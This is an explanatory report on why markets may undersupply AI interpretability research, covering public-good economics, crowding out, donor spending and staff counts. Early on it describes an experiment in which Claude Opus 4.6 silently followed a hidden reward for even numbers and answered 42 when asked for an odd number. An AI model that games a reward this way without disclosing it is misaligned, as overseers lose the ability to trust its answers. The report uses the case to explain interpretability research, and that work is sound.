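# Why markets undersupply interpretability research, and what funders have tried

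## Interpretability research and what economists mean by a public good

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by what happens inside the model. Most of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers choose a design and training data, then an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers to improve the outputs, so the developers cannot simply look up why the finished model works. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contrasts this with ordinary software, where a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. Anthropic says its interpretability team's job is to explain what models do and use the explanations to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from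 what it is actually doing.

Interpretability research usually requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and internal activity as well as its outputs. A company has this access to its own models, but outside researchers need either the company's permission or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

### From a strange answer to its cause

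A small experiment at Anthropic illustrates most of what an interpretability researcher does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it answered 42. The background instructions for the task included a line of code that assigned a reward to even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number when that line was present, never mentioning the reward, and always gave an odd number when the line was absent.

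The researchers then looked at the model's activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes between taking in text and producing more. They read them with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the tool without the mathematics. One copy of the model turns an activation into a passage of English. A second copy attempts to rebuild the activation from the passage alone, and training improves both copies until the rebuilt version comes close to the original. In the case of the number 42, the passages referred to a reward for even numbers.

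These passages often contain false statements, so this hypothesis about the cause needed a test. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the passage, turned both versions back into activations, and took the difference between the two. They added this difference to the model's activity at a single point, the end of the line about the reward. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while adding a random change had less effect. Since the edit altered only the part about reward, the result is decent evidence that something inside the model represented the reward and influenced the choice of number. However, this is a toy case, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

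Three older tools come up repeatedly in this report. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity, such as whether a request is harmful. Training a probe requires labelled examples of what it should detect. With such examples, simple methods can do well. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes and word-count classifiers with monitors built on language models, and the simpler methods did better on six of nine tasks.

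A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that are easier to read, each of which stands for something like a concept. Anthropic's researchers adopted it because most single neurons in their language models seemed to mix many unrelated words and ideas. Amodei reports that they found over 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, and suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts.

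A circuit is a group of features that work together. *On optimism for interpretability*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes circuits as features combined into algorithms. In Amodei's example, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature sets off a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" sets off "Austin". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to identify these kinds of internal parts and steps.

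### The two properties of a public good

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others (non-rivalry) and that others cannot easily be prevented from using (non-excludability). It need not be owned by the government or be especially good for the public.

A good can have both properties, only one of them, or neither, which makes four kinds. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives an international example of each. An oil reserve is a private good because burning the oil uses it up and the owner can keep others away from it. Fish in the open ocean are a common good because each catch leaves fewer fish, but nobody can keep other boats out. A satellite network is a club good because an extra user takes nothing from the others, but the operator can refuse service. A stable climate has both properties,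 so it is a public good.

People can benefit from a public good without paying for it. When research benefits people who did not pay for it, that benefit is a spillover, and a company that expects spillovers from its rivals has some reason to wait for them instead of doing the work itself. Blomquist and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI safety as a whole. They argue that markets may provide too little safety work because its benefits spread to everyone while its costs fall on whoever does it. How much a company underinvests depends on how much of the benefit it can keep, which varies greatly with what the research produces.

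### What the field produces, sorted

| Output | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the holder shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method or finding | No | Hardly, once it is out | Public |
| Trained tool | No | Yes, by keeping the file | Club, until released |
| Diagnosis of one company's model | No | Yes, by saying nothing | Club, until published |
| Skilled researcher's time | Yes | Yes, by employing the researcher | Private |

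Anthropic has published its method for building a natural language autoencoder. Any competitor can read the paper and build one, and doing so leaves no less of the idea for anyone else. Anthropic also benefited from other groups' research, since the method builds on earlier work by several of them, according to Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools.

Anthropic could probably have kept the method to itself for a while. Blomquist and colleagues accept that intellectual property rights can hold back an advance in interpretability for a time, but they expect the knowledge to spread anyway, in a field where people habitually post their papers and code for free. Secrecy might not have delayed the spread for long in this case, because another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at a closely related method while Anthropic's team was preparing its paper. A finding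 counts as a public good only if it is freely published. An unpublished finding is as easy to withhold as any trade secret, and Blomquist and colleagues list academic journals among their club goods, presumably because a journal can charge for access.

A trained interpretability tool is a file made for one particular model. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but the owner can decline to share it. Anthropic released its training code and trained autoencoders for several open-weight models, but not the autoencoders for Claude, which would be of little use to an outsider without white-box access to Claude. Even a free tool can take a lot of computing time to run. These autoencoders generate hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation they read, and computing time that one user takes is unavailable to others.

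A diagnosis is a finding about what is wrong with one specific model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one conversation, it still did so after researchers replaced the most obvious cue, the word "vodka", with "champagne". Readings of the model's internals had also pointed to Russian before that word appeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came to suspect the training data, and when they searched it they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

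Anthropic got most of the value of that discovery, since it owned the faulty data and was the only company that could fix it. Other developers got a useful warning about one kind of data error, but only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

Diagnoses of a model's problems can stay private even when outsiders make them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence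 behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Companies' own interests explain why they would pay for this kind of help, without any theory of public goods. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were struggling to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

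The same sort of diagnosis becomes a public good when the model is open enough. Ai2 (2026), an institute that publishes its models' training data and intermediate versions as well as the weights, describes how Goodfire studied its Olmo 3 model. One stage of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, had improved the model in general but also made it more willing to go along with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual pairs in which the answer marked as better complied and the other did not. Because those pairs are public, other researchers can check the finding, and anyone who trains a model on the same data can use it.

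Blomquist and colleagues class specialised talent, computing power and research funding as both rivalrous and excludable, which makes them private goods. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, worked on it at Google, then OpenAI, then Anthropic, and no two of those companies could have the same week of Olah's time. Researchers take their skills with them when they move, so an employer or foundation that trains a newcomer risks another organisation getting the benefit.

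### Where the label fits badly

The public-good argument gives a reason to expect underinvestment but does not measure it. Blomquist and colleagues also have several reservations about applying the argument to AI safety.

One difficulty is that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities work (research and engineering meant to make models more able). The paper uses interpretability as an example, since a better view of a model's internals might improve oversight but might also allow more sophisticated and riskier applications. Yet the same paper lists interpretability tools among the kinds of safety work that can be credibly separated from capabilities. Both statements could be true of different tools, but the case for outside money depends on which kind of tool is being funded. If a method also makes products better, a company has a commercial reason to pay for it, which weakens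 that case. The company may also have a commercial reason to keep the method secret.

Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to create a "unique advantage", especially in industries where customers value an explanation for a decision. In mortgage lending, for example, the law can require such explanations. Economists call a group "privileged" if one member has enough at stake to provide a public good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues discuss this possibility for states, but a large AI company could arguably be in the same position for some interpretability research.

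Their other two worries are about how the label affects behaviour. Calling safety a global public good makes it everyone's responsibility, which may take pressure off the few companies and governments best placed to act. And a company that expects to have to share its advances while bearing the whole cost may invest less, in which case the label would worsen the shortage.

### Push and pull

If there is a shortage of interpretability research, a foundation or government can pay for more in two ways. Push funding, such as a grant or fellowship, is paid before the work is done. Pull funding, such as a prize or a promise to buy, is paid for a result.

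Suppose a funder wants to know why models sometimes follow a reward instead of a request, as in the case of the number 42. With push funding, it would pay a few researchers' salaries and computing bills for a year, probably on condition that they publish. If they find nothing, the funder has lost the money, so a lot depends on choosing the right people. With pull funding, it would define in advance what counts as an explanation (say, correct predictions of how the model will respond to edits nobody has yet tried) and pay the first team that meets the standard. Failure then costs the funder little, but the funder has to describe a good answer before anyone has found one. The teams also have to cover their own salaries and computing in the meantime, which favours those who already have money.

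Either approach can cause crowding out, where outside money replaces spending that would have happened anyway. If a grant pays for a diagnosis that OpenAI would have bought from Goodfire regardless, it adds nothing to what the world knows, however good the diagnosis is.

Two questions remain. The first is whether the field produces too little, given how much of its output companies already have reason to pay for. The second is which remedies have increased rigorous understanding, meaning explanations that predict the effect of new interventions, beat simple baselines and hold up when others repeat the test. The second question is harder because funders usually know how much they spent and how many papers resulted, but can't tell from either figure whether the explanations were right.

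## Why a company stops short of the socially best amount

The standard argument that markets underfund research comes from two economists who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, around 1960. Richard Nelson published *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* gave the argument its general form in 1962.

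Nelson argued that a company that pays for basic research should expect much of the benefit to go elsewhere, because most of the research's economic value lies in the inventions it makes possible, and nobody can predict what those will be or who will make them. Almost fifty years later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of the old paper, including its preference for universities and public laboratories, which are more used to making their findings fully public than companies are. Nelson admits one mistake in the abstract, which was to assume that nobody could patent the results of basic research. In some fields, people had since done so. By 2006 the American patent office had granted patents on things like purified proteins and isolated genes, and some owners of patents on basic science had used them to keep rival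 researchers out.

Arrow treated research as the production of information and thought a competitive market would pay for too little of it, partly because research is risky. An insurer could in theory cover a company against a failed project, but then the company would have less reason to make the project succeed. Large companies can spread some of the risk by running many small projects at once.

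Information is also unusual because producing it costs the same however many people use it. Once a finding exists, the best price for it is the cost of passing it on, since any higher price keeps out someone who would have benefited, but that price leaves nothing to pay the researcher.

A company also has trouble collecting payment for its discoveries. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason ought to pay the discoverer, as should any inventor who tests related metals because of the discovery and anyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No patent law can collect from all of them, and employees who change jobs take much of their knowledge with them. Arrow concluded that the shortfall would be worst for basic research, whose output is useful mainly as an input to more research. Much of interpretability looks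 like this, since a better way of reading activations is worth little until someone uses it to learn something important.

Even an inventor with perfect patent protection may not capture the full gain from an invention. Arrow showed that if an invention cuts costs a lot, the most profitable royalty still leaves the product cheaper than before, so buyers keep part of the gain.

### A worked example

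The captured share is the fraction of a research result's total value that its funder can gain. A small model shows how strongly a company's research spending depends on this share.

Suppose that x million dollars of interpretability research is worth 100 ln(1 + x) million dollars to society, where ln is the natural logarithm. The numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve matters because each extra dollar buys less than the one before. After x million dollars of spending, the next dollar of research is worth about 100/(1 + x) dollars. Society should keep spending until that figure falls to one, at x = 99. The research is then worth about $461 million, for a net gain of $362 million.

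A company with a captured share of 20% gains only 20/(1 + x) from its next dollar, so it stops at x = 19. Past that point, more research would lose it money. The company hasn't behaved badly or miscalculated by stopping there.

The damage is smaller than the gap between $19 million and $99 million suggests. Research costing $19 million is still worth $300 million to society, so the net gain is $281 million, more than three-quarters of the maximum, because on this curve the first dollars spent produce most of the benefit. Now suppose the research can't start without an extra $50 million for equipment. The company could earn at most about $41 million before that expense, so it does no research, although society would still have come out more than $300 million ahead. Large up-front costs can therefore matter more than a low captured share alone.

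Next, suppose there are several such companies, each capturing 20% of the value of all the research, and they can read each other's papers. Whether there are two companies or five, the total stops at 19, because beyond that no company gains from adding to it. The model doesn't determine who pays, so one company might do all the research while the others only read it. Five companies would together capture all the value, so they would raise the total to 99 if they could sign an enforceable agreement to share the cost.

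This assumes that reading research is a perfect substitute for doing it, which is doubtful. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of an article by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, gives one reason companies might continue their own research anyway: taking part in a research community may be the best way to keep up with it. A company that needs its own interpretability researchers to make sense of other people's papers won't dismiss them just because a rival publishes more.

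A donor now offers $10 million for the same kind of work. The companies still want a total of $19 million, so they cut their own spending to $9 million and the total doesn't change. This is called complete crowding out, and in effect the donor has given the companies $10 million. A donation of $30 million would raise the total, but only to $30 million, because the companies would spend nothing.

Crowding out is complete here because the companies know about the donation before they set their budgets, see the donor's research as equivalent to their own, and care only about the total. Crowding out disappears if the donor funds a question that no company would have paid to study. When the captured share is below 1%, a company would lose money on even its first dollar of research, so it spends nothing and a $10 million grant adds the full $10 million of research.

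If the donor instead offers a matching grant that covers 80% of the company's research costs, each dollar of research costs the company 20 cents. The company keeps adding research until its benefit from another dollar, 20/(1 + x), falls to 0.2, which happens at x = 99. The company pays $19.8 million, slightly more than it would have spent alone, and the donor pays $79.2 million.

| Case | Total research ($m) | Companies pay ($m) | Donor pays ($m) | What drives the result |
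|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 99 | – | – | Each extra dollar buys less |
| One company, 20% captured | 19 | 19 | 0 | The company ignores benefits to others |
| Several such companies | 19 | 19 | 0 | Reading is as good as doing |
| Donor adds 10 | 19 | 9 | 10 | Same work, announced in advance |
| Donor matches 80% of cost | 99 | 19.8 | 79.2 | The match equals the share not captured |

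The match produces the best amount only because the donor knows the captured share. If the true share were 40%, the company would have stopped at 39 without help, and an 80% match would raise that to 199, twice the best amount. If it were 10%, the same match would raise the amount to only 49. The donor also has to be able to tell interpretability from other engineering, since a company that gets back 80 cents on the dollar has a strong incentive to count other work as interpretability. Arrow discusses a similar problem with cost-plus contracts, under which the American military reimbursed a supplier's costs and added a fixed fee. These contracts were notorious for waste, although a supplier that wanted another contract had some reason to limit it.

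The example also assumes that everyone knows the curve, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Nelson came to think that the standard theory, including the 1959 paper, treated uncertainty too neatly. Researchers often fail to imagine the path their work will take, and they can hardly attach a probability to a result they haven't thought of. The example is useful for seeing which way an incentive pushes, but not for setting a budget.

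### Spillovers, outside harm, blind buyers and closed models

Economists usually cite knowledge spillovers to explain why a company captures only a small share of the benefits of its research. Companies underinvest in interpretability for at least three other reasons as well, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the spillover argument to AI safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, which did not fund the paper. He starts from a regularity in economics that intangible assets, such as algorithms, spill over more often than other assets. Safety research is nearly all intangible, and the exploratory part also has to be paid for before anyone knows what it will earn.

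These two features make each other worse under competition. A fixed cost is easier to justify when a company can spread it over many sales, and more competitors usually means fewer sales for each. A diagnostic method that costs $50 million to develop might be profitable for a company with the whole market but lose money for each of five companies with a fifth of the market, even if none of them could copy the others' work. Spillovers reduce the return further.

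Trout doesn't claim that this applies to all safety work. Developers have put much effort into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, because small improvements to it show up in the product. The worry is about research further from a product. Trout lists mechanistic interpretability among several young fields that feed into AI safety, dating its serious beginning to work on circuits in 2020, and concludes that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory research. That seems fair as a suspicion, but the evidence consists of general findings about intangibles and the youth of the fields, with no estimate of how much interpretability research is missing. Trout later considers which research a shared insurance pool for developers might fund, and says only "possibly" for mechanistic interpretability.

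Even if no knowledge leaked, a company would capture a smaller share of the benefit from its research when the harm prevented would have fallen on outsiders. Suppose an interpretability team finds and removes a tendency in a model that would have helped criminals make fake intimate images. The people who would have been in those images benefit most, and they aren't the company's customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of harm as an example of a market failure, and adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

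Trout distinguishes between accidents that hurt a product's users and accidents that hurt third parties. Users who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives the company some incentive to make it safer. Third parties have no such influence, so the incentive to protect them depends more on legal liability. But a company can't pay out more than it has, which limits how much a very large accident can cost it. The company may therefore capture only a small share of the value of research that prevents such an accident, however well the courts work. A patent would help with spillovers but not with this limit on liability.

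Another problem arises when buyers can't judge an explanation. Arrow had already pointed out that buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. He suggested that they might instead use the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose a bank wants to know why its lending model turns down certain applicants. A correct explanation is worth $1 million to the bank and a wrong one is worth nothing. If half the explanations on offer are correct and the bank can't tell which, it will pay at most $500,000 for any of them. An interpretability company that needs $600,000 to test its explanation properly will either skip the tests or leave the market.

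In interpretability, even the seller may not know whether an explanation is correct. Anthropic had to run an experiment on the model's activity to check its explanation of the number 42, and a customer such as a bank would have trouble repeating that experiment.

Companies have ways around the problem. Rosenberg suggested that basic research can signal competence in some unusual markets, such as those where the government is the only buyer, so a company might publish good papers partly to win customers who can't assess its product. Independent certification can also help. Trout notes that insurers have begun to cover small and medium-sized accidents with AI products, which in effect puts a third party's money behind a claim of quality. Trout sees this as a reason to doubt that the market for ordinary product safety is failing badly. But an insurer can set a price by counting accidents, without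 knowing whether anyone's account of the model's internals is true.

White-box access is a different problem, because a foundation with $80 million and a good team still can't buy it unless the developer agrees. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have internal systems more capable than anything they release, which widens the gap between what their own staff can examine and what outsiders can. Independent researchers also often lack the computing power to study training methods as well as a company can. Open-weight models are a partial substitute, since researchers can use them to develop methods but not to find out what is wrong with a model whose weights they can't access.

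Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an outside inventor selling to a competitive industry would, assuming that only the monopolist could invent in its own market. Say a monopolist makes $50 million a year from a product and would make $60 million from an improved one, a gain of $10 million a year. In a competitive industry, an outside inventor with the same improvement could collect up to the full $60 million in royalties, if the cost saving were large enough. Each leading AI developer is likewise the only possible supplier of certain research about its own models, although it competes hard with the others and so isn't a monopolist in Arrow's sense. It may have little to gain from looking for a flaw that customers haven't noticed.

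### When the developer sells to other companies

Most of this reasoning assumes that the developer uses its own research. But developers often sell access to a model, and other companies build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes safety spending in such a chain. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use a language model to deal with customers. When the model goes wrong, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice to someone who only wanted to know about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

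The game has four stages. First, the provider enters the market and decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the access fee. Next, each agency decides how much more safety training to do on its own data. Finally, they all compete for customers by choosing how much to sell. Tsoy solves the game backwards, so everyone acts knowing how the later stages will go.

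An agency's cost per unit of output is a + b/Nᵝ, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for insufficient training, β is how easily the model learns, and N is the effective number of training examples. N equals k + nᵖ, where k is the amount of the agency's own data, n is the amount of the provider's, and p (a number between 0 and 1) discounts the provider's data for being less relevant to travel.

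Each agency has a target for N and supplies only what the provider hasn't. If the provider does more, the agency does that much less, until it does nothing. This is the donor's problem again, within a supply chain. It also means that while the agencies are still doing some of the training, subsidizing the provider doesn't change the total, but subsidizing the agencies raises it.

The provider may underinvest in training because it must split the gain from each deal with the agency it bargains with. Its training helps every agency at once, but it profits only through the fees. If the agencies pay by subscription, the provider's portion of the gain equals its bargaining power, which works much like a captured share. With half the bargaining power and p = 0.5, Tsoy's formula puts the provider's training at a quarter of the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit, provided the agencies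 are doing some training of their own. The agencies would be better off paying for more training as a group, but they bargain one at a time.

Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others. Its gain from those customers is mostly the others' loss, so the agencies train more than would maximise their joint profits. With five agencies selling quite similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each aims for about 1.9 times the level of safety that would be best for the industry's profits. If consumers' gains from lower prices are counted too, the excess falls to about 9%. Even that may not be a real excess, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. More competition doesn't always increase safety, because adding agencies reduces what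 each one earns and therefore what each will spend on training.

These results are not a forecast for interpretability. In the model, safety means fewer ordinary errors, which a company achieves by collecting more training examples, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Collecting more examples does not explain why an AI model misbehaves, and there is no comparable formula for how costs fall as understanding improves. The bargaining problem probably does apply to interpretability. If a developer's interpretability work saves its business customers money, the developer gets only the share it can negotiate into its fees.

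### How competition can produce too much research

The agencies' excess is one of several effects that could reverse the argument. Economists call it business stealing when part of what a company gains from research is profit taken from its rivals. If stolen profits raised the company's gain in the worked example to 120% of the research's value to society, it would spend $119 million, and the last $20 million would produce only about $18 million of value. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) describes how such rivalry can lead to an "arms race", in which companies do more research than is good for society.

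Races can also be wasteful because companies duplicate work, as when several pursue a patent that only one can have. Suppose the five companies in the example each secretly spend $19 million on the same question. Together they spend $95 million, close to the best total of $99 million, but society learns only what $19 million could have bought. High total spending is therefore weak evidence against undersupply unless the work is varied or shared.

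Some duplicate research is worth funding. Arrow recommended funding a wide variety of approaches early on, when nobody knows which will work, and dropping the weaker ones as evidence comes in. Chalnev and Anthropic's team independently arrived at similar ways of turning activations into English, which arguably made the idea more credible. Overlap among five secret teams doesn't add credibility in this way, because nobody can compare their results.

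Companies may also overinvest in research to make an improvement before their competitors do. Trout reviews work on first-mover advantages, in which an early improvement wins market share and a larger market share makes the next improvement more profitable. But this rewards whatever research wins customers, which may not be safety research. If safety research brings a lower return than making the model more capable, the race can pull money and people away from it. According to Trout, this pressure is especially strong for start-ups, because falling behind a competitor is a more immediate threat to them than a rare disaster. So the AI industry could easily spend too much on research as a whole and too little on interpretability.

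Spillovers and business stealing also work against each other, as Trout points out. A company can't win many customers with a method that its rivals soon copy. Overinvestment is therefore most plausible for interpretability work that a company keeps private and uses to improve a product or win contracts, and least plausible for published methods, where the case for undersupply is strongest.

### What economists have measured

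Theory can't settle which effect is larger, and some people reject the case for public support altogether. In a 1996 book, Terence Kealey argues that science would do better without government money. A review in Issues in Science and Technology, *A Science Funding Contrarian*, calls his reading of history wide but selective. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American support for computing research, accepts that there are serious theoretical objections to subsidising research but finds that the evidence supports the usual presumption that markets provide too little of it.

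In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen made the best-known attempt to separate the two effects. They measured how close pairs of American companies were in technology, based on whether they patented in the same fields, and in the product market, based on whether they sold in the same industries. A company should benefit when another company that uses similar technology but sells something else does more research, and lose when a direct competitor with different technology does more. Comparing the two shows which effect is stronger.

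A boom could raise research and profits together, making it falsely appear that one caused the other. To avoid this problem, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for reasons that have little to do with a company's prospects. They found that a company's research benefits other companies through spillovers and also takes business from rivals, with spillovers clearly the larger effect. They estimated that the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

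Lucking and colleagues extended the data to 2015 and enlarged the sample from 705 companies to 1,985. They estimated that an extra dollar of research had a social return of 58%, about four times the private return of 14%. The spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, after a temporary rise during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004.

Dividing 14 by 58 gives a captured share of about 24%, close to the 20% in the worked example. A company with that share would stop at 23. If the ratio were two to one, the share would be 50% and the company would stop at 49. These conversions are rough, partly because a company's private return can include profits taken from rivals, which add nothing to society's total. By either estimate, the typical company in the data does much less research than would be best.

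The average may not apply to interpretability, because the data cover all kinds of research at companies with at least one patent, in years before language models were an industry. Interpretability researchers often publish their methods instead of patenting them, which should lower the share of the benefit that their companies capture from those methods to below the average. But the share was probably well above average for a diagnosis like the one that traced Claude's stray Russian to faulty training data.

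## How much money and labour goes into interpretability

Nobody publishes a total for what the world spends on interpretability. OpenAI reports all its research and development spending on one line of its accounts, and most donors group interpretability under AI safety. An estimate has to start with the number of people working on interpretability, because they are easier to count than the money.

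### The people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 organisations that do or once did technical AI safety research, and estimates that the active ones had about 620 full-time-equivalent staff. McAleese found organisations with an AI search tool and estimated each one's staff from its website. Most employees of large AI companies do other work, so for those companies McAleese used research agendas and published work, and tried to count only teams that spend all their time on technical safety or interpretability.

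Each organisation got one label. Ten of them carry the label "interpretability".

| Organisation | Estimated staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's university group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's university group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2 |
| Total | 122 |

The 122 interpretability researchers on the list make up about a fifth of the technical safety staff. A third of them work at Anthropic, and 57% work at either Anthropic or Goodfire, neither of which depends on grants.

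Giving each organisation a single label overcounts interpretability researchers in some places and undercounts them in others. All 40 of Anthropic's people count as interpretability researchers, though some presumably do other safety work, and Goodfire's 29 presumably include people who run the business. The 30 people at Google DeepMind count as general technical safety, although McAleese gives its mechanistic interpretability team as an example of a team included in the count. OpenAI's 15 appear under language-model safety. McAleese also accepts that the numbers for Google DeepMind and Anthropic may be too low, since both have grown quickly and have staff who work on safety only some of the time.

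Universities are probably the biggest gap. The list leaves out, for example, a professor and three students who study the insides of language models in a department that has never called itself a safety organisation. A university safety researcher made this complaint in a reply to the post, and suggested looking for more missing names at Chinese research institutes. In that researcher's view, the count measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, which is useful to know but smaller than the size of the field. The list also includes Apart Research, a safety organisation, twice, with 10 staff in one place and 40 in the other, so the total of 620 is at least 10 too high. This error doesn't affect the 122.

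The total of 122 people would drop to about 90 if half of Anthropic's people and a third of Goodfire's do something other than interpretability. But the total could also be higher. The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* cites 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, which thinks that several thousand people work on major AI risks if one includes the big labs and universities. McAleese counted about 490 people in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work on top of the 620, and interpretability makes up 11% of the two groups combined. If "several thousand" means 3,000 and the same share applies, the field has about 330 people. Both figures rest on guesses, and the higher one could easily be too low.

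McAleese's data stop in September 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the count since. Technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year. Another year at that rate would give about 750 people, nearly 150 of them in interpretability. But an earlier forecast was too low. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, 22% below the later count. Some of that gap comes from a more complete list rather than faster hiring, because the new data also include many more people in earlier years.

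### From people to dollars

If an interpretability researcher costs $500,000 a year, which is a guess that includes salary, office and a modest amount of computing, then 122 people cost $61 million a year. The total would be about $30 million at $250,000 each and $122 million at $1 million each.

Computing could cost much more than salaries. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that pace, it spends close to $40 billion a year. The share used by its interpretability team isn't public, but 1% would cost about $400 million, more than six times the estimate for the entire field's staff, and 0.1% would cost about $40 million. Some interpretability methods, such as natural language autoencoders, use a lot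 of computing, so an estimate based on headcount could be far too low.

### What donors give

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most complete public list of donors. Manifund, which runs a website where people apply for grants in public, last updated the bulletin on 1 November 2026. Its main table lists 13 funders, and the total below is the sum of their rows.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
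|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The 2026 column is much less certain than the 2025 one because it consists mostly of plans. Coefficient's $1 billion is its planned spending on all catastrophic risks, including some unrelated to AI. By November, its public database listed $287 million of grants for 2026 from the two funds that Manifund tracks. Adding three large grants missing from the database brings the total to about $527 million, although one of them covers two years.

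The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an even less certain figure. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes defences against biological and cyber attacks and research on how AI affects young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target.

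Some money is also counted twice. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, and several donors give through Lightcone Commons as well as on their own. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture. That seems right, since dropping BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and Manifund's own row would take only $64 million, or about 3%, off the 2026 total.

Almost all of this is private money. The bulletin mentions some public programmes outside its main table, such as AI Forge, through which two American government agencies fund university research on interpretability and related subjects, with awards of about $1.5 million. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, but companies and foundations have also paid into it. Including the whole British fund would raise the 2026 total by about 2%.

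A crude way to estimate how much of the giving reaches interpretability is to assume that its share of the money matches its share of the staff. Interpretability has 11% of the safety staff that McAleese counted, and 11% of the donors' total would be $62 million in 2025 and about $200 million in 2026. This is probably too high, since Anthropic and Goodfire can pay their researchers with money from investors and customers. Without those two companies, interpretability has about 5% of the remaining staff, which would give $29 million in 2025 and $94 million in 2026. Even these figures depend on donors giving as much per interpretability researcher as per person working on a policy campaign, and there isn't much reason to believe they do.

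Grant records might eventually give a better answer. *Announcing Trace* introduces a database in which Manifund collects AI safety grants and lets users break them down by cause. By November 2026 it covered $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants, going back to 2007. But Manifund fills gaps in the data with rough estimates, and some gaps are large. It estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million over its lifetime, and can itemise only 9% of that.

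Grants that fund several kinds of work are also hard to tally, because somebody has to decide how much of each grant counts as interpretability. Money set aside for interpretability alone is easier to identify. *Funding* (2026), a list for people seeking grants, includes a pilot programme from Schmidt Sciences that offers $300,000 to $1 million for methods of detecting and reducing deception in language models. Schmidt had announced no winners by 1 November, so even this programme's total is unknown.

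### Three comparisons with capabilities work

People who think interpretability is neglected often compare it with spending on capabilities. The result depends mostly on what they count as capabilities spending.

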